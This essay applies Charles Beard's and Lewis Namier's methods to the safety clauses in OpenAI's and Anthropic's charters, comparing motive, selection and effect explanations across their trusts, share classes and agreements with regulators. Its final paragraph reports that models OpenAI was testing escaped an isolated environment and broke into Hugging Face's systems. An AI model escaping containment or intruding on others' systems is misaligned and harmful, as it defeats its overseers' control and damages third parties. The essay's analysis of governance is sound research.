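# Do Economic and Network Ties Explain the Safety Provisions in AI Developers' Charters? Beard's and Namier's Methods Applied

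## Two historians' methods and the question they raise about AI developers

The historians Charles Beard (1874–1948) and Lewis Namier (1888–1960) explained political institutions by examining what the people in them owned, who had given them their positions, and whom they were related to. Beard, an American, did this for the United States Constitution in 1913. Namier, who worked in Britain, did it in 1929 for the House of Commons of the 1760s.

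Their approach could in principle extend to a newer kind of founding document. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Each has a charter, here meaning any document that fixes who governs a company and for what purpose, such as a certificate of incorporation, a trust agreement, a published founding charter or a binding agreement with a regulator. Both companies' charters contain safety provisions, which are clauses that allow or require someone to put the safety of AI ahead of profit or speed. The companies explain these clauses by their mission. A follower of Beard or Namier would ask who wrote them, what those people stood to gain, and who their friends were.

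### What Beard and Namier claimed

Beard (1913) wrote that earlier American historians had mostly credited the Constitution to divine guidance or to the political genius of the Germanic peoples, or had edited the documents without offering a hypothesis. In *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution of the United States*, he proposed that four groups had driven the movement for it: people with money, holders of public securities, manufacturers, and those in trade and shipping. The Articles of Confederation, the weak agreement that joined the states before 1787, had served all four badly. The men who met at Philadelphia to draft a replacement were, with a few exceptions, "immediately, directly, and personally interested" in the result.

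Public securities are the easiest example. These were the government's promises to repay what it had borrowed, and under the Articles their market value had fallen far below their face value. A national government with sound finances could pay them in full, so a delegate who held many of them had a reason to want the new system. History News Network's *Charles Beard was Actually a Hamiltonian* reproduces the passage in which Beard guessed that holders gained at least $40 million from the Constitution. Beard searched Treasury records to find out which delegates held securities, and historians have disputed his data ever since.

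Beard looked for a pattern across groups and did not think that every framer acted for personal gain. Alexander Hamilton, he wrote, acted for broad reasons of government policy rather than personal interest, and James Madison owned no public securities. But if nearly all the merchants, lenders and manufacturers supported the Constitution, and most of its opponents were non-slaveholding farmers and debtors, Beard argued, that would go a long way towards showing that a set of economic interests had made it, and not "the whole people". In the preface to *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution of the United States*, he called his pages "frankly fragmentary".

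Namier studied the House of Commons member by member, asking why men went into politics, what they got out of it and what decided how each of them behaved. This departed from the accepted account, in which two parties, Whig and Tory, fought over principles. He used collective biography, also known as prosopography, in which the historian collects the same facts about every member of a group (family, career, patrons) and looks for patterns. Peter Thomas recalls, in a review of Namier's 1929 book *The Structure of Politics at the Accession of George III*, that Namier came to believe one could describe the political life of the period without ever using a party name.

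According to Thomas's summary, historians who followed Namier identified a minority of members of parliament who held government posts and always supported the government. When one ministry replaced another, these members voted with the new one. Their posts explain this voting record better than party principle does.

Beard's evidence concerns economic interests, meaning money that a person stands to gain or lose from a decision. Namier's also covers network ties, meaning links between two people through employment, funding, kinship, friendship or a shared institution.

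### Who governs an AI developer

In an ordinary company, the shareholders own the business and elect a board of directors, which sets the broad course and hires and fires the chief executive. If the directors neglect profit, the shareholders can replace them. Founders who worried that profit would crowd out caution have used legal forms that weaken shareholders' control. One is the nonprofit parent, which has a purpose but no owners and can appoint the company's board. Another is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose along with the shareholders' financial interests. A third is the trust, in which trustees hold property for a purpose or for other people's benefit. That property can include voting shares.

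OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In an October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. MLex's *Altman lays out new OpenAI corporate structure following regulatory approval* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, describing the result as "nonprofit in control, public benefit corporation sits under it". According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace any of them at any time, though it owned only 26% of the Group's stock when the restructuring closed. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, has pointed out that only the Foundation can appoint directors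 but it is not the only one that can remove them.

The parent, the OpenAI Foundation, and the company, OpenAI Group, have formally separate boards with nearly the same members. The main exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The Foundation announced Christiano's appointment to its board and the committee in 2026. Both men attend the Group's board meetings as non-voting observers. Their committee oversees safety across the whole organisation and can delay or halt the release of a model.

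Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust attached and no nonprofit above it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company amended its charter when it closed its Series C round in 2023, creating a new class of stock, Class T, for the Trust, a body of outsiders. The Trust has five seats, and its rules are meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. Class T is now a single share, which pays nothing and lets the Trust elect most of Anthropic's directors.

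Anthropic added a second special share when it sold stock to the public in November 2026. Before such a sale, a US company must file an S-1 registration statement disclosing who owns it and how it deals with insiders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Class F share, also without economic rights, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, including the vote for directors whom the Trust does not choose. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, whereas Class T has no end date.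 Employees get their own class, with votes on a few matters. Class N, held by Amazon, Google and others, has the same claim on profits as ordinary stock but carries votes only where the law requires them. Members of the public can buy Class A, which gives them a share of the profits and very little voting power.

### Motive, selection and effect

"Ties explain the safety provisions" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

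Beard's kind of claim is about motive. It holds that the drafters, the people who wrote or approved the charter, put a clause in because they gained by it. Supporting it requires evidence of what financial interests the drafters held when they wrote the clause and what they expected it to do for them. Wealth they acquired later does not establish either. Dario Amodei, for instance, wrote most of OpenAI's published founding charter while he was the company's vice president for research, according to TIME. He is now chief executive of Anthropic and very rich on paper, but that fortune cannot have been his reason for anything he wrote in the charter, because Anthropic did not yet exist.

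It can also be a claim about selection, that ties decided who got to draft or who got a seat. Namier's patrons are one example, and Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* records another from 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, left OpenAI's board that autumn because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping her brother Dario to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined the board in September. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show who proposed Toner or why. The Information described the board in 2024 as shedding its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, in favour of people with experience of running large companies. The OpenAI Foundation announced that two more chief executives, of the bank BNY and the digital bank Nubank, joined both OpenAI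 boards in 2026.

Or it can be a claim about effect, that ties determine how people use a clause once it exists. The Safety and Security Committee has the same power to halt a release whoever sits on it, but a bank's chief executive and a safety researcher might use that power very differently. Only the members' conduct can show whether ties have this effect. Not For Private Gain (2026) dates the most significant test of OpenAI's new arrangements to nine months after the restructuring, long after the drafters had finished.

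Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company, which counts against the idea that money will sway how they vote (effect). But this has no bearing on why the founders, who did own stock, set up the Trust (motive), or on whether the trustees came from among the founders' acquaintances (selection). Similarly, proof that every trustee was an old friend of a founder would not establish whether the Trust would ever defy the founders, since old friends sometimes do.

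Nobody appears to have applied either historian's method by name to an AI developer. Legal scholars have come closest. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that both companies take billions from investors who want profit and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. They find only one earlier case of this arrangement, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and judge that it failed. Weiss (2026) calls the deliberate division of control and economic rights among founders, investors and others "Aligned Structuring". Both works focus more on how the offices are designed than on the lives of the people who hold them.

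Journalists have looked at the people, but not very systematically. Semafor's *AI industry’s tight-knit leadership class reinforced* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival developer Google DeepMind, was an early investor in Anthropic. The Information's organisation chart, *Anthropic*, may be the closest thing to one of Namier's lists. It covers 64 people with power at the company, several of them formerly at OpenAI. Money between firms is easier to trace. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) includes a network graph of investments with Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA at the centre, but it leaves out the individual people Namier would have wanted to see.

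### How far the comparison goes

In some ways AI developers suit these methods better than Beard's and Namier's own subjects did. The groups are much smaller. Fifty-five delegates attended at Philadelphia and more than five hundred men sat in the Commons, but only seven people, all from OpenAI, founded Anthropic, and a dozen or so sit on OpenAI's boards. A researcher could write a decent biography of each. The drafters also worked behind closed doors, as the delegates did in 1787, so outsiders have to reason from circumstances. And they meant the text to bind their successors, which is why a share with no end date deserves the suspicion Beard brought to constitutions. In the 1935 edition of his book, quoted in Graber's *Beard & Uber-Beard* (2014), he urged readers to ask of constitutional theories "What interests are behind them", which is also a fair question about Class F.

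The comparison works less well for ratification. Beard needed a losing side whose property he could compare with the winners', and the U.S. Constitution had opponents at the state conventions. OpenAI's directors approved the terms of the 2025 restructuring unanimously. The nearest thing to outside consent was almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who act for the public but are hardly an electorate. At Anthropic, investors can decline to buy shares. When a vote is unanimous, historians cannot compare supporters with opponents, however good the biographies are.

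The people who run an AI developer can often rewrite its charter, whereas the framers could not rewrite the Constitution by themselves once the states had adopted it. OpenAI changed its structure in 2019 and again in 2025, and Anthropic added the Trust in 2023 and the founders' share in 2026. By Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Such a charter is more like a series of drafts by people whose interests change between drafts, so any claim about motive has to be about a particular clause at a particular date.

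The interests have changed enormously. Beard's security holders owned paper that existed before the Convention met, and they could estimate how a stronger government would affect its price. Most of the wealth at stake in AI came later, and the companies created it. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, by Lichtenberg's figures, so each holding was worth roughly $20 billion at that price, or about $4 billion after the 80% that each has pledged to give away. Nobody could have calculated these values in 2023. OpenAI's S-1 is confidential, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026)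 notes, so outsiders cannot make the same calculation for its insiders.

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, and its value grows with the company. No director personally owns any of it, so a Beard-style list of the directors' property would miss it, even though it gives the nonprofit that oversees safety a large financial reason to want the business to thrive.

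Self-interest also explains safety provisions less easily than it explains the provisions Beard studied. Those protected their drafters' property, whereas a safety provision, at least on its face, allows somebody to reduce the value of the drafters' own shares.

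## Theory: what self-interest predicts about a safety clause

Beard could state in advance how self-interested people would act. His theory predicted that holders of the government's debt would support the Constitution, and he would have been wrong if most of them had opposed it.

Self-interest gives a much less clear prediction for a safety clause. Suppose a charter lets a committee delay the release of a model. The delay may cost months of sales, and Dario Amodei has admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026). But the same clause may attract a bank choosing a supplier, or a researcher who would otherwise work elsewhere, and so earn more than it costs. A follower of Beard can explain a strong clause as advertising and a weak one as protecting profits, so neither finding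 tests whether self-interest shaped the clause.

The remedy is to write down the predictions before opening the documents. Outsiders can usually find out who drafted a clause and when, who can enforce it, and who can amend it. The power to amend matters because even a strict clause doesn't bind its authors if they can easily repeal it.

### Why anyone would write a rule against themselves

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster explains why people might restrict their own future choices. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song will lure him to his death, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast. Elster thought of constitutions in a similar way, as a means for people in a calm moment to prevent themselves from doing what they will want to do in a panic. The founders of an AI company might expect competition to tempt them one day into releasing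 a dangerous model, and so give somebody else the power to stop them.

By *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster had backed away from much of his earlier view that societies use constitutions to bind themselves. He now thought that framers are often binding other people, such as their opponents and successors. He cited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that in politics people only ever try to bind others. Elster also doubted that a society can bind itself at all, since nobody outside it can enforce the constraint.

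Anthropic's Trust illustrates the first doubt. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers who worked on the Trust, describes a safeguard for stockholders that only a supermajority of them can use. The required supermajority grows over time, partly because of "the increasing need for commitment" as the technology becomes more powerful. This rule resembles self-restraint, but it restrains whoever owns the stock. If outside investors owned most of it, the founders were mostly restraining those investors rather than themselves.

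The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained restraint without appealing to temptation. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they imagined selfish people choosing a voting rule without knowing which side they would be on in later votes. Let *k* be the number of people who must agree before the group can act. The expected harm to you from other people's decisions, *E(k)*, falls as *k* rises, because harmful decisions become harder to impose. The effort of bargaining, *D(k)*, rises with *k*, because more people take longer to persuade. Each person wants the *k* that minimises *E(k)* + *D(k)*, and people who are equally uncertain about their future positions will want much the same rule. The more damage a bad decision could do, the larger *k* should be. So even selfish people might require a larger supermajority as the technology becomes more powerful.

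Buchanan and Tullock's argument depends on people being really uncertain about their future positions. Founders are generally fairly sure they will still be running the company in a few years, and Beard's case rested on the framers knowing what they owned. If Buchanan and Tullock are right, we should expect fairly even-handed rules early on, before anyone knows who will end up in the strongest position, and more self-serving amendments once people know.

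### Five ways a clause could pay

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that nonprofit businesses exist because buyers sometimes cannot judge what they are buying, a problem he called contract failure (summarised in Hwang and Lund, *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, 2025). A patient in an emergency can't compare hospitals, and may suspect one with shareholders of lowering quality for their benefit. A nonprofit has no shareholders to enrich, so the patient has more reason to trust it. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer later modelled how nonprofit status could attract even a selfish entrepreneur. The entrepreneur gives up some of the gain from lowering quality, and can charge more because buyers know this.

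An AI company's customers can test a chatbot's answers, but they can't easily see whether the developer skipped a safety test. Nor can donors or job applicants. If drafters wrote a safety clause to reassure these people, we would expect them to have adopted it shortly before they needed the money or labour, and to have advertised it. We would also expect outsiders to be able to check compliance and block amendments, since a promise that the founders can withdraw by themselves isn't very reassuring.

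Hwang and Lund doubt that contract failure is the full explanation, because nonprofit foundations control Carlsberg and IKEA, and most people can judge the quality of beer and furniture. They propose that a sincere and specific purpose partly replaces shareholder supervision by giving managers a direction and motivating staff. They open with Anthropic as an example. A founder who wants committed employees also has a selfish reason to adopt such a purpose, so the main difference in their theory is that the purpose appeals to recruits instead of customers.

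Investors want a different kind of reassurance. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, TIME reports, Anthropic's investors and clients spent the weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. Israel told them that it could not. A clause strong enough to reassure a worried researcher might well alarm an investor, so anyone who explains a safety clause as reassurance has to say first whom it was meant to reassure.

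A safety clause can also keep founders in control, because a safety mission gives them a respectable reason to want control. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give its co-founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

Such a mission can be expensive for the company. Fried and Reiter point out that controlling founders will support a mission that lowers profits if their personal satisfaction outweighs *their share* of the loss. A founder who owns a fraction *s* of the company will accept a loss *L* whenever the personal benefit *B* is greater than *sL*. A founder with 2% of the shares bears $2 million of a $100 million loss, and the other shareholders bear $98 million. If control was the motive, we would expect the drafters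 to have added the clause when investors were about to gain votes. We would also expect the clause to restrain investors but not the founders, and the founders to be able to amend it. A clause that lets outsiders dismiss the chief executive is evidence against this explanation.

Or the drafters may hope to avoid regulation and liability. A company with its own safety committee can tell legislators that a new statute is unnecessary, and tell a court that it took reasonable care. If this is the motive, we would expect lawyers and policy staff to write the clause while a bill, investigation or lawsuit is pending. We would also expect that only the company can enforce it, and that management can relax it once the legal threat has passed.

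Anthropic has publicly asked for rules on AI, which is hard to reconcile with that motive but has drawn another accusation. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", a remark quoted in *Anthropic’s $380 Billion Question About Safety and Growth*. The suspicion is that a firm already paying for safety research gains when the law makes its competitors pay for it too.

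The desire to hurt rivals is a weak explanation for a charter clause, because the clause burdens only the company that adopts it. Fried and Reiter expect "unguarded" firms to rush into any profitable business that a guarded one gives up. The clause could hurt rivals only if it became a model for a law or an industry standard. If that was the aim, we would expect the company to campaign for the same rule to be imposed on everyone, the clause to demand little that the company doesn't already do, and the company to keep a way to loosen it if competitors aren't bound by the same rule.

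Finally, drafters may want to give power or money to their friends, which is the motive Namier would have examined first. A safety clause can create seats on a committee or board of trustees, and often a budget to spend. If this was the purpose, the drafters should be people who expected to hold the offices, or people close to them, and they should have written the clause when the seats or funds were about to be created. The clause should also give the office-holders wide discretion and let them choose their own successors and control amendments.

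### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's, an unusually well-documented case, to study how self-appointed guardians behave once they can override investors.

Ben & Jerry's founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, had combined the business with progressive causes, but by 1999 its shares had fallen almost 50% from their peak. To secure its purchase of the company in 2000, Unilever agreed to an eleven-seat board and filled only two of the seats. The other nine went to the company's existing directors, who could elect their own successors and could be removed only by one another. Unilever controlled finance and operations and chose the chief executive, while the board oversaw the social mission, brand integrity and charitable giving.

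By 2025 the Ben & Jerry's Foundation was receiving about $5 million a year from the company, and two of its trustees were also on the company's board. Anuradha Mittal, a trustee since 2012, became chair of that board in 2018. The foundation supported the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit that Mittal ran. Namier collected ties of this kind, but these are poor evidence of why anyone wrote the clause, because Mittal joined the foundation twelve years after Unilever signed the agreement.

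Unilever and the directors kept their disagreements private for two decades. In July 2021, the board decided to end the Israeli licensee's contract in order to stop sales in the West Bank. The company announced the decision over Unilever's objection. Several U.S. states sold their Unilever securities. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, estimates that Unilever's market value fell by $20–26 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the rights it needed to keep selling in Israel and the territories indefinitely.

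Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians hurt investors and also got the opposite of what they wanted. It is hard to know how much of the financial loss the guardians caused, because investors also disliked Unilever's bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer business, which became public in January 2022. But the claim that the guardians got the opposite of what they wanted doesn't depend on the share price. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

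The directors' independence did not last. In 2025, Unilever moved the business into a new company, Magnum. Magnum then declared that Mittal no longer met the criteria for a seat, according to CFO Brew (2026), and Cohen accused it of dismantling the board. The directors' power to choose their successors gave them little protection once Magnum began to apply the eligibility rules.

Fried and Reiter also see double trouble at OpenAI. The directors fired Altman, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave, and he came back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats, and several safety-minded researchers later left to start competing firms. This reading requires that the directors acted for safety, and Fried and Reiter claim only that they did so "apparently at least in part". The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid"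 with it, and Stokel-Walker notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that people still dispute what happened.

In May 2026, before Anthropic published its S-1, Fried and Reiter described the stockholders' supermajority as a "kill switch" that investors could use to fire the company's guardians. They think few companies will voluntarily adopt guardians without one. If investors demand this power in return for accepting a safety clause, interest-based explanations predict that drafters who need outside money will write a clause that investors can cancel. Drafters who refuse, and accept worse terms as a result, are putting safety ahead of their own financial interest.

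Most critics worry that guardians will do too little. In 2020, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School and Lucian Bebchuk argued that ordinary directors will favour shareholders whatever they promise everyone else, because investors appoint them and their pay often rises with the share price. In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), written after the crisis at OpenAI, Tallarita expected even creative structures to "struggle to tame the profit motive" because AI companies need so much capital. Board Agenda (2023) quotes his conclusion that company governance may help for a while but cannot replace public regulation of catastrophic risks.

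Tallarita's argument applies less directly to Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake. He discussed their case after the S-1 appeared, in Frazier's interview with him, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), which covered what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Financial pressure can still affect trustees who have no stake, in ways that a list of their own property would not show. Fried and Reiter list the standard ones: investors can withhold funds, business partners can make demands, a founder can be too valuable to lose, and employees who own shares can revolt.

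### Conviction, compulsion and copying

The companies say the founders believed what they wrote. This explanation deserves as much suspicion as the selfish ones, because it can fit just as many outcomes. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may also think the world is safest if their own company wins, and could then sincerely justify founder control, rapid fundraising and a weak safety clause.

A more useful version predicts that the drafters will give up something they would like to keep. It also predicts that they held their views before they could profit from them, and wrote the clause before customers or regulators asked for it. People whom the founders don't control should be able to enforce the clause against them, and the founders should be unable to repeal it alone. A clause in a document that hardly anyone reads is also a good sign, because drafters who want to reassure the public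 need the public to notice it.

The law may leave the drafters little choice. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI never really chose its arrangement, apart from initially deciding to be a nonprofit, and that everything afterwards was the best it could do under the constraints. If compulsion explains a clause, its wording should match a regulator's demands and its date should follow a legal proceeding. A regulator or court should be able to enforce it, and the company should need official permission to change it. Fried suspects that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general for looser terms if its structure gets in the way of a public share sale. Such a request would be evidence that the terms bind. Compulsion can't explain why the founders chose a nonprofit in 2015, though, so for OpenAI the question about motive shifts to that decision, ten years earlier.

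A lawyer may simply have copied the clause from somewhere else. Lichtenberg traces ideas in Anthropic's share structure to companies run by Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk and to the *New York Times*. Hwang and Lund cite figures showing that about 1,400 foundations control businesses in Denmark, so the idea of a nonprofit owner was also available. If drafters copied, an outside law firm should have supplied the text at a routine moment such as incorporation or a financing round. The wording should closely match earlier companies' documents, with the usual remedies and the ordinary amendment rules of company law.

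The guardians themselves look much less likely to have been copied, since the only precedent was Ben & Jerry's. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who knew OpenAI's version best, both left to found AI companies, and Gioino reports that neither adopted guardians. This also counts slightly against the conviction account, unless they had concluded from experience that guardians don't work.

### Whether interests and ideas can be separated

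All of this assumes that one can separate a drafter's interests from the drafter's ideas. The historian Richard Hofstadter, who had admired Beard as a student, came to think that Beard could not. White sets out the objection in *Charles Beard & Progressive Legal Historiography* (2014). Hofstadter suspected that Beard explained ideas in order to demote them, so that only interests would remain. He also thought that Beard oversimplified the relationship. The ideas people inherit shape what they take their interests to be, so they do not first perceive their interests and then choose ideas to suit them. The framers had lived through a revolution, and Hofstadter did not believe that one could remove its influence from their motives and find a purely economic interest.

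White's simpler point in *The Political Economy of the Original Constitution* is that having an economic interest in the Constitution hardly proves that someone supported it for that reason. He is objecting to weak evidence, so better evidence could answer him. Hofstadter's objection is more serious because even a perfect record of everyone's property wouldn't answer it.

A student might become convinced that advanced AI could kill everyone, win a grant to study the problem, take a job on a developer's safety team, and ten years later draft a clause that creates a safety committee with a budget and several seats for experts. She believes in the clause, but it also raises the value of her expertise and will probably lead to jobs for her friends. Her belief came before her salary, so the salary can't have produced it, but she now has a financial reason not to change her mind. If she is right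 about the danger, avoiding it also serves her interest in staying alive. Hofstadter would say it is a mistake to ask which motive was the real one, and he seems to be right about this clause.

But in some of her other choices, what she believes is right conflicts with what is good for her career. She has to decide whether the committee should include experts from outside her field who might think her work useless, and whether it should be able to shut down the project that pays her. She also has to decide whether she would accept a rule that removes her after one term, and whether she would resign and give up her shares if the company ignored the committee. If she repeatedly chooses the option that is bad for her and better for safety, her financial interest is a poor explanation of the clause. It is a much better explanation if she writes an excellent mission statement but reserves every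 seat for her colleagues.

So the objection rules out the general claim that interests rather than ideas produced the safety provisions. It still allows narrower claims about particular features of a clause, if interest and belief would have led the drafter to write those features differently.

### Predictions

The table sets out what each explanation predicts. Several make some of the same predictions, and evidence for those can't decide between them. For example, reassurance and founder control both predict a clause around the time of a funding round, but they differ on whether the founders can amend it alone. Reassurance and conviction are the hardest to separate because both predict a clause that really binds. The best evidence for telling them apart is whether the drafters wrote the clause before they had anyone to impress. A clause may also have several causes, or one cause when the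 drafters wrote it and another when their successors kept it.

| Explanation | Who drafts the clause | When | Who can enforce it | Who may amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring donors, staff or customers | Founders, with a particular audience in mind | Shortly before they need that audience's money or labour | Outsiders, who can at least check compliance | Founders only with outsiders' consent |
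| Keeping founders in control | Founders and their lawyers | When investors are about to gain votes | Founders, against investors | Founders alone |
| Forestalling regulation or liability | Lawyers and policy staff | While a bill, investigation or lawsuit is pending | Only the company itself | Management, which relaxes it once the threat passes |
| Burdening rivals | Policy staff | Alongside a campaign for a law or industry standard | A regulator, against every firm, if the campaign succeeds | The company, if rivals remain free |
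| Giving power or money to one's own circle | Future office-holders or people close to them | When new seats or funds are about to appear | The office-holders, at their own discretion | The office-holders, who also choose their successors |
| Sincere conviction | Founders who held the view before it paid | Early, before outsiders ask for it | People whom the founders do not control, against the founders | Nobody without the consent of people independent of the founders |
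| Legal compulsion | Regulators, or company lawyers answering their demands | During a legal proceeding | A regulator or court | The company only with official permission |
| Copying a template | An outside law firm | At incorporation, a financing round or another routine moment | Whoever has the usual remedies in company law | Directors and shareholders under the ordinary rules |

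## The documents: what the charters say about safety

Several of those predictions depend on who can enforce and amend a clause, which depends partly on the kind of document it is in. A certificate of incorporation, which legally creates a company, is the hardest to change. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where a company's directors must approve an amendment to the certificate and its shareholders must then vote for it. A class of stock also gets a separate vote on any amendment that would damage its rights. A contract is easier to change because only the parties need to agree. A board can replace one of its own resolutions at its next meeting, and a company can rewrite a policy on its website in an afternoon.

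The clauses can be compared by what triggers them, who may act under them, who can enforce them, who can amend them, and what they could cost shareholders.

### OpenAI's purpose and its 2018 Charter

OpenAI's first certificate of incorporation, from December 2015, created a nonprofit to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology was meant to benefit the public, and the corporation would try to release it as open source "when applicable". The certificate ruled out private gain, but its statement of purpose did not mention safety.

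OpenAI now describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. A purpose like this applies to everything the directors do, without a particular event to trigger it, and they could cite it to justify pausing a project or speeding one up. It also doesn't specify who builds AGI. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has at times described its mission as building AGI, which would be a very different purpose. If the directors concluded that humanity would be better off without OpenAI's AGI, shareholders could lose nearly all of their investment.

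A nonprofit usually has no shareholders to approve an amendment, so the Foundation's board can change the Foundation's purpose, subject to supervision by the attorneys general, who enforce charities' purposes. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI about the restructuring, preserves the nonprofit's mission "as of the Recapitalization", so it fixes the mission only on that date. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission, but the notice clause doesn't mention changes to the Foundation's own mission. Because the memorandum describes the two missions as identical, the directors could hardly change one without the other in practice.

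In April 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a page of principles. Although it is neither a certificate nor a contract, it contains the most expensive promise either company has made. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

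Shareholders would then be paying OpenAI's staff to help a competitor win. But the Charter names nobody to decide whether the rival's values are good enough or its chances better than even, and OpenAI's managers would have a strong incentive to decide that the rival falls short. The word "before" also lets them keep competing as long as they expect OpenAI to build AGI first. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

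Until 2025 it was unclear who could have enforced the promise. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC [public benefit corporation] will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain reads this as a duty to adopt the Charter. On its face, the wording only requires OpenAI to publish the Charter, though the attorney general could argue that OpenAI has also promised to use the principles. The memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address and doesn't attach the text, so OpenAI might be able to edit the page and still comply. The page still included the promise in September 2026.

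### OpenAI's terms since October 2025

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a party to the memorandum, which makes it unlike anything Anthropic has signed. A San Francisco court resolves disputes under it, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement with nearly the same terms.

The most important term in OpenAI Group's certificate limits what directors may consider on safety and security issues. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's purpose. On these issues, the certificate lets directors consider only the mission, which rules out "the pecuniary interests of stockholders." Delaware law allows this because directors run a company except where its certificate provides otherwise.

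OpenAI had earlier promised only that safety decisions "must always be guided by this mission". That wording would have let directors also consider the cost to shareholders, which the final wording forbids.

It is less clear when the rule applies than what it prohibits. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue, and Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. Suppose a competitor launches a model and OpenAI's managers want to bring their own launch forward by two weeks. The directors can consider profit if they treat this as a question of timing, but not if they treat it as a question of safety. Someone has to decide first which it is, and it isn't obvious that the rule bars them from considering profit when they do.

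The rule also restricts only the directors' reasons for a decision, so a director who sincerely believes that the world is safest with OpenAI in the lead could approve a hasty release for the sake of the mission. To enforce the rule, an attorney general would have to prove the directors' motives, and board minutes seldom record concern for the share price.

Repealing the rule would take a vote of the Group's directors and shareholders. It might also need the Foundation's written approval, which the memorandum requires for six actions, including any amendment to Article III of the Group's certificate, which states the mission, and any change that would disproportionately harm the Foundation's special shares. If the rule is in Article III, the Foundation can veto its repeal, but the memorandum doesn't give the rule's location. Repeal is also not on the list of events that require 21 days' notice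 to the attorney general. Even so, repealing the rule would probably put OpenAI in breach, because Bonta expressly relied on the rule's existence when he agreed not to object to the restructuring.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a more concrete power. Its authority began with a resolution of the nonprofit's board on 15 September 2024, which lets it oversee safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". Under the memorandum, the Foundation and the Group will sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions relating to safety and security. The committee can also require precautions, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

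Neither company has published a stronger safety clause, but this one mainly covers releases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least one of the models was unreleased, and halting a release does not stop a model from causing harm during testing. The approval right might cover decisions about testing, depending on the wording of the contract, which OpenAI has not published.

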